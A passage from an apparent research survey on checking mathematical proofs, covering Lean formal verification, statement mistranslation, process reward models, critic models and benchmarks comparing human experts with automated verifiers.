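The largest proof of the year was written from the start for a computer to check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model Claude. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities around Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.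 That certification depends on the answers to four questions.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it as part of Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the statements and found them identical |
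| Is the proof valid? | Several independently written checkers accepted it |

The last question needed several checkers because any one might have a flaw. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 of bugs that AI models helped to find in Lean's core program and in other checkers. Breitner had just built a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability, and the community used it on the Riemann proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte copies of the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition in them.

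Mathematicians accepted the theorem before they could follow the argument. Rubinstein's human-readable guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was 265 pages long by 22 November. At that point it reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses without fully proving any of them. A version of the Lean proof posted on 25 November has only 76,000 lines, but reading it would take about 400 hours at the 19 seconds per line that mathematicians spent on short proofs in the eye-tracking experiment.

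### Checking what a formal statement says

A formal proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the rules of logic, but a person still has to confirm that it is the intended theorem. Buzzard's post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, namely that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

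Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon discover that mistake, because no proof could succeed. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone had required a, b and c to be positive but restricted n to multiples of 4, the statement would be true and provable by an argument Fermat found. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement would see that most of the theorem was missing.

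In OpenAI's release, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary from the paper instead. OpenAI had not claimed that its code covered every main result.

Misstatements can also be hard to see. *Maestro* (2026), a system that writes Lean proofs, disproved 22 statements in benchmarks for such systems, and most were mistranslations. One came from a problem to prove that f(1/2) is irrational, where f is a power series. Someone had typed "f 1/2", which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. The series has no finite sum at 1, and Lean gives such sums the value 0, so the formal statement was that 0 is irrational.

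People mistranslate statements even when they are careful. The *Annals* team wrote its 50 statements by hand and reviewed them. Language models then audited the statements, and the team confirmed mistakes in 11 of them, or 22%. With so few statements, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 13% to 35%. Another collection, Formal Conjectures, had 3,604 statements in October 2026 and had already needed 511 fixes for mistranslation.

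The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case. Mathlib's version fits in a few lines. In it, every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the input 1, where the function is undefined but Lean has to assign a value. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

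Alpöge's release also proved a more general hypothesis, using statements written for the release itself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros whose real part is 0. Changing that one symbol to allow equality would have made either statement false.

Other theorems require far more reading. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. At 19 seconds a line, checking them would take about 30 hours. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. That is good evidence that the statement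 is true, but weaker evidence that it is as strong as the intended theorem.

The author of a paper is often the best person to check its formal statement, because only the author knows the intended meaning of an ambiguous sentence. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading. In Google DeepMind's collection, by contrast, AI agents reviewed the translations, and the papers' authors are listed as not yet contacted. According to the site, people still need to verify that the code matches the papers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but fear that haste would cause lasting damage.

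### Whether the theorems survive

Many mathematicians would reply that the errors referees miss usually do little harm, because someone can repair the proof and the theorem turns out to be true. The classic example is Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem. Heawood salvaged enough of the argument to prove that five colours suffice. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* records that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using Kempe's chains on around 1,500 arrangements of countries.

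Formalization also supports the reply. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists famous results that now have formal proofs, including the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). By October 2026, AI systems had formally proved 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems, after the team had supplied the missing assumptions. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) reports proofs of all 340 target results in a textbook and says that gaps in the literature can usually be filled.

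There are exceptions. The theorem that Voevodsky and Kapranov published was false, and the 60-page manuscript's author still has no proof of the missing claim. One of the 22 statements that *Maestro* disproved was already wrong in the research paper it came from. The favourable examples are also a biased sample, since people choose to formalize theorems that are famous, widely used and almost certainly true. Obscure papers get no such attention, and a false theorem in one of them may never conflict with another result.

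Even where the reply is right, it applies only partly to reasoning traces. Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a theorem before they can prove it, such as worked examples or agreement with known results, so a faulty proof can still end in a true theorem. Other people then use the theorem and may find a serious mistake later. Most traces have one reader, who may have no independent reason to believe the answer, and nobody builds on the reasoning afterwards.

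## How automated step verifiers work and how accurate they are

In two recent tests, the best automated verifiers judged more than 80% of individual steps correctly, but they were right about the first error in only 66% to 71% of cases. The texts in both tests averaged about nine steps, so these figures don't measure how well verifiers find errors in a trace of several thousand tokens.

A short solution that Zheng and colleagues print shows how the three kinds of verifier work. The problem asks for the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model wrote a solution that runs, in shortened form:

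1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°, and n = 28.

The right answer is 152. The first error is in step 3, and it is easy to miss because the step begins with a true remark, that cosine is symmetric about 180°. The correct formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ).

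### Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a score instead of a next word. Its input is the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, and the score is its estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Suppose it gives the four steps above scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, step 3 is the first step below the threshold, so the verifier reports step 3. With a threshold of 0.1 it would accept the whole solution, and with 0.97 it would wrongly report step 2.

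Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use a formula that needs no threshold. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the scores, the probability that the first error is at step j is

r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ).

For step 3 this gives 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.74. The probability of no error is the product of all four scores, 0.11.

To train a PRM, researchers need many steps already marked right or wrong. Human labels, such as OpenAI's PRM800K, are expensive, so researchers usually have a model finish the solution several times from each step and mark the step correct if any continuation reaches the known answer. Yang and colleagues ran eight continuations per step for nearly a million steps, which took about 23,000 hours of processor time.

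Labels made from continuations can mark wrong steps as correct and correct steps as wrong. A model continuing from step 3 of the cosine solution might start again without the bad formula and reach 152, and step 3 would then count as correct. A weak model might fail every time it continues from step 2, and that step would count as wrong even though it is sound. When Yang and colleagues had two different models write the continuations, the labels matched on only 79% of steps, and less often in solutions with more steps.

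A strong language model can also label the steps. In the same study, human annotators approved 96% of the labels from OpenAI's o1 but only 67% of those from GPT-4o.

Most PRMs score each step without an explicit way to represent a repair. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built one in. Their PRM estimates the chance that a step breaks a sound argument and the chance that it repairs a broken one. The probability that the argument is sound after a step is then

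(sound before × chance of no break) + (broken before × chance of repair).

Suppose step 3 lowers this probability to 0.10, and the model then adds a step that corrects the formula. With a 2% chance of a break and an 80% chance of a repair, the probability rises to about 0.82 (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.80).

### Critic models

A critic model needs no special training. Zheng and colleagues gave general language models a problem and a solution with numbered paragraphs. They asked the models to review each paragraph and then give the number of the first one containing an error, or −1 if they found none.

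One of the critics, QwQ-32B-Preview, accepted the first two steps of the cosine solution, then went back and forth over several identities in step 3. It finally tested 30°, which showed that the formula in step 3 is false, because the cosine of 30° is √3/2 and the cosine of 150° is −√3/2. A person can check this explanation in seconds.

A critic may give a different verdict each time it runs, so researchers often run it several times and take the most common answer. With eight runs, QwQ-32B-Preview's F1 on PROCESSBENCH rose from 50.9 to 71.5 out of 100. Voting removes occasional errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the critic makes in most runs.

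*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared voting with running the critic separately on each step. The table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Runs per solution | F1 on PROCESSBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| One review of the whole solution | 1 | 75.5 |
| Eight reviews of the whole solution, with a vote | 8 | 77.8 |
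| One review of each step | about 8 | 78.6 |
| Eight reviews of each step, with a vote | about 60 | 82.8 |

Separate reviews did slightly better than voting when both used about the same number of runs. Reviewing each sentence of a 156-sentence trace eight times would take 1,248 runs.

### Formal proof checkers

Before Lean can check the cosine solution, a person or a language model must turn each step into a formal statement with a justification, usually a theorem from the library Mathlib. Lean's cosine function takes radians, so 568° has to be written as 568 × π/180.

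To check an inference, Lean puts the step's values into the cited theorem and compares the result with the step's equation. For step 4, the theorem cos(−x) = cos x gives cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which matches. Step 3 has cos(180° − 208°) = cos 208°, but the relevant theorem, cos(180° − x) = −cos x, gives −cos 208°, so Lean rejects the proof at that line.

Lean would also reject a true step with a missing or unsuitable justification, so a rejection shows only that the proof is incomplete. To show that the formula in step 3 is false, someone could prove in Lean that it fails for a particular value of θ, such as 0, where it would make 1 equal to −1.

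The translation can also hide an error. A language model asked to formalize this solution might correct the bad formula and write a valid proof that n = 152 works. Lean would accept that proof even though the original solution is wrong. The guesses and abandoned attempts in a raw trace have no natural formal counterpart, so people normally formalize only the finished argument.

### How PROCESSBENCH measures verifiers

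Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public collections, ranging from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The researchers then chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam. They still hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators independently marked the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed.

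The table describes the solutions that remained. The last two columns show how often the first three experts all agreed.

| Collection | Solutions | Right answers with a faulty step | Agreement on flawed solutions | Agreement on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
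| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Even with reference solutions, the first three experts agreed on the error's location in fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The solutions discarded from PROCESSBENCH were probably even harder, so verifiers' scores on it may overstate how well they would do on an unfiltered set.

The next table gives some of the F1 scores from the original paper in December 2024. They are now mainly of historical interest.

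| Verifier | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, eight votes | Critic | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM, labels from continuations | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

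Every verifier did worse on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, and the drop was mostly larger for PRMs than for critics. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the PRMs' weakness to labels made from continuations. But the PRM with human labels also started from a model that specialized in mathematics, so comparing it with the other PRMs doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

Published PROCESSBENCH scores from 2026 come from small models built to test training methods. The PRM by Gan and colleagues has about 4 billion parameters and averages 65.8. Without its ability to represent repairs, it scores slightly lower, at 64.5, perhaps because the older models in PROCESSBENCH rarely corrected themselves. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without correctness labels, using a language model's own estimates of where the errors were. It scored between 39.8 and 58.3 on the four collections.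 Neither result shows how well the best verifiers perform, and no PROCESSBENCH score is known for the leading models of late 2026.

### Harder proofs

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues used 80 problems from mathematical olympiads held in 2024 or later. Most require a proof or another open-ended answer, so a verifier can't just compare final answers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake or lacked enough support.

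The scores below are the same kind of F1 as on PROCESSBENCH.

| Verifier | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

The last row shows how poorly a score on one benchmark can predict performance on harder material. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on PROCESSBENCH, one of the best results of early 2025, and the task in the last row is also to find the first error.

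Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers fail mainly by marking nearly every step correct. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only 10% of wrong ones, as calculated from the balanced accuracy and F1 scores they published.

All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do considerably better, but no *Hard2Verify* scores are known for the leading models of 2026.

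### Why the first error is harder to find

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on records of AI agents that searched the web, ran commands or dealt with customers. The 1,000 records contain 8,509 steps. Two people labelled each step as correct, neutral (a reasonable attempt that achieves little) or wrong. They agreed on 89.1% of steps before discussing the rest.

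The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. To test this, the researchers had other people label 100 of the records without suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84% of steps, so any influence was probably modest.

The strongest verifier, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking turned on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly, but it found the first error, or recognized that there was none, in only 65.8% of records. Since the model tends to label steps as correct, its success rate on records with errors was probably lower.

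Fan and colleagues suggest that an early mistake causes later ones, which makes the original hard to identify. Their labelling rule also widens the gap, because it counts a step as wrong if it depends on an uncorrected mistake. Suppose a record has ten steps, the first error is at step 4, and every later step depends on it. A verifier that marks only steps 6 to 10 as wrong has labelled eight of the ten steps correctly, but it gets no credit for finding the first error.

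A single false alarm can have a similar effect. If the same verifier wrongly flags step 2 but labels every other step correctly, it gets nine of the ten steps right and still identifies the wrong step as the first error.

To find an error at step 5, a verifier must accept four sound steps and then reject the fifth. If each judgment independently had an 81.6% chance of being right, the verifier would succeed 36% of the time, or 67% for an error at step 2. The measured success rate of 65.8% is higher than this would predict for records with late errors, perhaps because some records are easy throughout. Many of the mislabelled steps may also have been neutral ones that the verifier called correct, which doesn't affect the search for the first error.

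### False alarms

False alarms are hard to count when the only reference is the final answer, because a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* examined 90 cases in which Llama-3.1-70B reached the right answer but a 7-billion-parameter critic flagged at least one step. The researchers read the first flagged step in each case.

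Of the 90 flagged steps, 40 (44.4%) contained a real error and the other 50 were false alarms. In one solution with a real error, the model stated that two circles did not meet at the origin, although both passed through it, and still reached the right answer. Treating every objection to a right answer as a false alarm would have raised the count of false alarms from 50 to 90, an overcount of 80%.

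With 90 cases, the true share of real errors could be between about 35% and 55%. The critic was also a small model from early 2025, and the study's own researchers decided which flags were justified.

Stronger verifiers raise fewer false alarms. *Hard2Verify* reports two scores for GPT-5's judgments of whole solutions. Together they imply that GPT-5 was correct on 94% of one group, either the correct solutions or the flawed ones, and on 86% of the other. The scores don't show which group had the higher accuracy, so GPT-5 wrongly rejected either 6% or 14% of the correct solutions. When few solutions are flawed, even a 6% rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

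### Longer traces

Yang and colleagues ran the best available test of PRMs on long traces. They had a model write 800 solutions in the style of a reasoning model, with frequent checks and changes of approach. Reasoning of this kind averaged 5,376 tokens on their high-school competition problems and 12,908 on harder problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They divided each trace into steps of roughly 400 to 500 tokens, which made errors easier to locate than with sentence-length steps.

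Existing PRMs either accepted too many wrong steps on these traces or rejected too many correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 97% of the correct steps, but 37% of the steps it accepted were wrong. Math-Shepherd's PRM rejected 62% of the correct steps.

Yang and colleagues trained their own process reward model (PRM) on traces with repairs. It accepted 81% of correct steps, and 15% of the steps it accepted were wrong. This is a large improvement, though the comparison may favour their PRM because o1 supplied its training labels and helped label the test. The PRM rejected the other 19% of correct steps. If these false alarms were independent, it would clear only about 6% of correct 13-step traces.

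Comparing the four task collections in *AgentProcessBench* is the closest thing to a test of how length affects newer verifiers' accuracy. The table gives results for two models with thinking turned on.

| Task collection | Average steps | Gemini 3 Flash: steps judged correctly | Gemini 3 Flash: right about the first error | DeepSeek-V3.2: right about the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4 | 75.8% | 70.4% | 69.2% |
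| GAIA | 7 | 79.7% | 65.2% | 49.2% |
| BFCL | 10 | 81.8% | 64.0% | 54.4% |
| τ²-Bench | 14 | 83.4% | 63.6% | 65.6% |

As the records get longer, Gemini judges more steps correctly but is right about the first error slightly less often. DeepSeek does worst on GAIA and better on the longest records. The collections differ in subject and difficulty as well as length, and with 250 records in each, chance could explain Gemini's decline on first errors. Fourteen steps is also far fewer than the hundreds of sentences in a long trace.

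### Which conclusions from early 2025 still hold

In early 2025, He and colleagues tested verifiers on DeltaBench's long traces and found that reasoning models did no better than ordinary language models. In later tests on shorter texts, reasoning models mostly did better. Fan and colleagues found that turning on thinking in Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy by 6.1 percentage points at judging steps and 5.3 points at finding the first error. One exception is GPT-5.2, whose chat version judged 74.8% of steps correctly, compared with 71.0% for the thinking version.

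Specialized PRMs are also no longer the obvious choice for accuracy. In early 2025, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM beat most open critics on PROCESSBENCH, but GPT-5 scored far higher than it on *Hard2Verify*. PRMs are still useful where cost matters, because they can score a whole solution in one pass without writing a review.

The finding that verifiers struggle with long traces has not been overturned. Even GPT-5 did poorly when Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 DeltaBench traces, and no known study has run a similar test on the leading models of late 2026.

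## People and automated verifiers compared on mathematics and science

Comparisons of people with software usually use reference labels that come from people. If an expert's own verdicts count as the truth, the expert has a perfect score by definition and no software can do better.

A fairer method is to score the software and a second person against the same first person. This measures agreement, which is usually lower than accuracy because the first person makes mistakes too. If two checkers err independently, at rates p and q, the chance that they give the same right-or-wrong verdict is

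(1 − p)(1 − q) + pq.

Two experts who are each right 95% of the time will agree 90.5% of the time. A perfect verifier would agree with each of them only 95% of the time.

A comparison of people and automated verifiers depends less on one reader's verdict if it uses planted errors, formal proof checking, or another expert to settle disagreements. With planted errors, someone must still decide how serious each one is.

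The best software now agrees with experts about whether a finished proof is correct about as often as experts agree with each other. It does worse at deciding how much credit a flawed proof deserves. These results come from finished solutions, not raw reasoning traces.

### FindTheFlaws

Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws, a collection of five datasets that includes CELS, to test whether a checker can tell if a solution contains an error and say what the error is. One dataset consists of computer programs, and the other four cover mathematics, science, medicine, law and language.

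- **Modified TheoremQA** has 95 university-level questions, mostly in mathematics and science. GPT-4 planted an error in an expert's solution to each, and the researchers checked and revised the results.
- **GPQA Diamond Plus** has 191 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts revised most of them to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access.
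- **Adversarial MedQA** has natural errors. GPT-4 answered 319 medical exam questions, most of them chosen because it got them wrong, and two clinicians evaluated each answer. The researchers used the 222 questions on which at least one clinician agreed with the answer key.
- **CELS** has the expert-reviewed arguments on surgery, law and Lojban. The researchers left out sentences on which the reviewers disagreed.

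The first task was to judge whether a solution, or a single sentence in CELS, was correct. The second was to describe the error in an incorrect one. A version of Claude Sonnet checked whether each description matched the expert's.

The human scores come from people who had not written the labels. The table compares them with the scores of the best model of early 2025 on each dataset, which was o3-mini for medicine and surgery and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for law and Lojban.

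| Dataset | Human checkers | Flawed items rejected by people | Flawed items rejected by software | Correct items rejected by people | Correct items rejected by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | One clinician per question | 44.4% | 78.1% | 8.1% | 0% |
| CELS law | One expert per sentence | 81.6% | 85.6% | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| CELS Lojban | One expert per sentence | 86.7% | 91.8% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
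| CELS surgery | Majority vote of three clinicians | 89.7% | 84.7% | 8.5% | 5.9% |

According to the original abstract, experts beat even the best models on some combinations of dataset and task. Among the datasets in the table, that was clearly true only for Lojban, where the expert judged 92.3% of sentences correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 83.7% correctly. The expert did better only because they rejected fewer correct sentences. The model rejected slightly more of the flawed ones. The expert judged only 181 sentences, from 20 arguments, while the model judged 962.

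People did worst on the medical questions, where they accepted more than half of the flawed answers. Some of those verdicts may reflect differences in medical practice, because the questions follow US standards and many of the project's clinicians worked in the UK. The questions also come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen the answers during training.

The next table shows how often people and software named the right error. The last column comes from the version Recchia and colleagues published at the 2026 AAAI conference, which added spring 2025 models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.

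| Dataset | People | Best model, early 2025 | Best model, AAAI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 34.4% | 66.2% | 80.4% |
| CELS law | 58.7% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| CELS Lojban | 86.7% | 71.5% | 86.6% |
| CELS surgery | 84.6% | 81.9% | 81.9% |

The experts lost their lead in Lojban within a few months, when o3 matched them. The abstract of the AAAI version no longer mentions experts beating the best models.

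The paper's "expert baselines" for the mathematics and science questions came from a language model, not from people. The researchers showed the model the correct and flawed solutions side by side and asked it to find the first error. In the original version, it agreed with the solution authors on 92.6% of the TheoremQA questions and 73.8% of the GPQA questions. The best models that saw only the flawed solution scored 74.7% and 65.4%. The gap shows how much a correct solution helps a checker, but it is not evidence that people do better than software.

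On TheoremQA, o3-mini rejected 98.9% of the flawed solutions but also 23% of the correct ones. On GPQA, it rejected 95.8% of the flawed solutions and 44% of the correct ones. If one GPQA solution in ten were flawed, only about 19% of the solutions it rejected would actually be flawed.

### Right-or-wrong verdicts on competition proofs

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) made the best direct comparison in *The Open Proof Corpus*. They collected 5,062 proofs that language models wrote for competition problems and recruited 13 judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their countries' selection for it. The judges marked each proof correct or incorrect, following written rules about which omissions to tolerate.

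Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five runs. Each of these figures could be off by about three points, so they don't show whether people or GPT-5 did better.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the 90.4% figure that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, GPT-5's true accuracy would be about 94% on a single run and 95% with voting. These accuracy estimates are too high if people and GPT-5 tend to miss the same errors.

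Most disagreements between judges arose because one of them had overlooked an error. If that explained every disagreement, each judge would have missed the error in roughly 8% of the flawed proofs. The students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment did far worse, accepting 18% to 29% of flawed solutions to school problems. The judges were specialists, though, and usually had an official solution to compare with. For most of the project they also had a list of possible problems from another language model, and two judges who see the same list are more likely to agree.

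Newer models have also done well when they have a reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested several on proofs that experts had graded from 0 to 7, counting 6 or 7 as a pass. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts' verdict 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time.

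Grayzel then ran three cheaper models on 1,000 proofs. The published precision and recall are enough to work out how many failing and passing proofs each model rejected.

| Judge | Failing proofs rejected | Passing proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 72% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90% | 19% |
| Majority of the three | 84% | 9% |
| Any of the three rejects | 93% | 22% |

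The choice of model matters less here than how strict the rule for rejecting a proof is. The strictest rule misses only 7% of the failing proofs but rejects more than a fifth of the good ones. The benchmark gives each proof a single human grade, so there is no comparable score for human graders.

In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a panel of IMO medallists reviewed 50 proofs without seeing an automated judge's scores. In 48 cases, they agreed with the judge on whether the proof solved the problem. The panel passed all 36 proofs that the judge had accepted and two of the 14 it had rejected. Because the sample is small, as many as about 10% of the proofs the judge accepts could still be wrong. The panel members read different proofs, so the study cannot show how often they would have agreed with each other.

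### Partial credit and harder mathematics

Software does even worse compared with people when it has to decide how many points a flawed proof deserves. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026) planted errors in official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each meant to lower the score by a certain number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

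The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. They gave identical grades 58% of the time, and their grades were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

In the main test, every model scored below 0.70 against the experts' grades, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53. Part of that drop is unsurprising, since the marking scheme sets how many points each step is worth. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked only for a right-or-wrong verdict, GPT-5 did equally well with and without the official solution.

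Some of the shortfall comes from how the researchers used the models. When Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade and then compare the arguments, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 0.66. The remaining gap to the experts' 0.76 could be due to chance, because the comparison used 48 solutions to only six problems.

The same study shows that planting errors does not completely solve the problem of reference labels. Claude Opus 4.6 planted errors worth a specified number of points, and experts graded 50 of the resulting proofs. Their grades were within one point of the intended grade 83% of the time, but the two experts who graded each proof were always within one point of each other. Either the model misjudged how serious some of its errors were, or both experts missed the same ones.

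Grades for individual proofs are also much less reliable than averages over many proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade 840 solutions by 14 models. The models' average grades from Gemini correlated with their averages from human experts at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. In a separate test, models sorted single proofs into four categories without a reference solution. The most accurate, o3, chose the experts' category 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

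Models differ widely in how they grade university mathematics. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 proofs for *QEDBENCH*, usually with two experts per problem and a third to settle disagreements. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. The model must therefore have passed at least 70% of the proofs that the experts failed. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored proofs too high, by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

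People agree less as the mathematics gets harder, which makes automated verifiers harder to evaluate. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, graders gave the same score on a four-point scale in 56.2% of comparisons, though some were working outside their speciality. *GTBench* (2026), on graph theory, compared two human experts with a language model in two sets of ratings. The experts agreed with each other more than with the model in one set (0.57 against 0.48 and 0.50) and less in the other (0.52 against 0.64 and 0.55).

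None of these comparisons includes the leading models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

### Errors that software misses

Software can accept an invalid inference that looks like a familiar one. Luong and colleagues describe a solution that established A ≥ B and A ≥ C and concluded that B ≥ C. This is invalid, since B ≥ C is false when A is 10, B is 3 and C is 7. Their automated grader often missed errors of this type.

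A good layout can also mislead software. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader based on o3 that sometimes gave high marks to proofs that had all the expected sections and lemmas but whose central claim was false. The grader also tended to treat a fatal gap as a missing justification and award partial credit. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), software sometimes gave too much credit to seriously flawed reasoning when the final answer looked correct. Human readers have similar weaknesses, so a person and a verifier may well miss the same errors.

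Models are often worst at checking their own work. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o3 correctly judged 87.8% of Qwen3's proofs but only 76.9% of its own. Three of the four models they tested this way did worst on their own proofs. This is a reason to use a different model to check a reasoning model's work.

Software can also be too harsh on an unusual proof. In another of Luong and colleagues' examples, a model found a new solution but left a condition out of its main lemma. The human grader saw that the condition was easy to add and gave 6 points out of 7. The automated grader marked the whole solution wrong because the lemma was false as written.

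### Errors that people miss

People agree more readily on whether a final answer is correct than on whether the reasoning behind it is. The graders in *IMProofBench* agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 70.4% on whether there was a calculation error and 66.7% on whether the logic was wrong. Calculation errors leave little room for differences of opinion, so in many of the disagreements over them, at least one grader had probably missed an error or reported one that was not there.

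There is less evidence on how often software finds errors that human graders missed. Luong and colleagues say their grader shows potential for this but give no count. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, the automated judge and the medallists gave different scores in 20 cases, and the judge's score was lower in all of them. It may have noticed small faults the medallists overlooked, or it may have been too strict.

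Grayzel asked GPT-5.5 to settle a small number of disputes between language-model judges and human graders without telling it who had given which verdict. But GPT-5.5 is also a language model and may share the judges' weaknesses. The faulty lemma in Zeilberger's refereed paper is a clearer case, because Lean exposed the mistake and the author confirmed it.

### Time and cost

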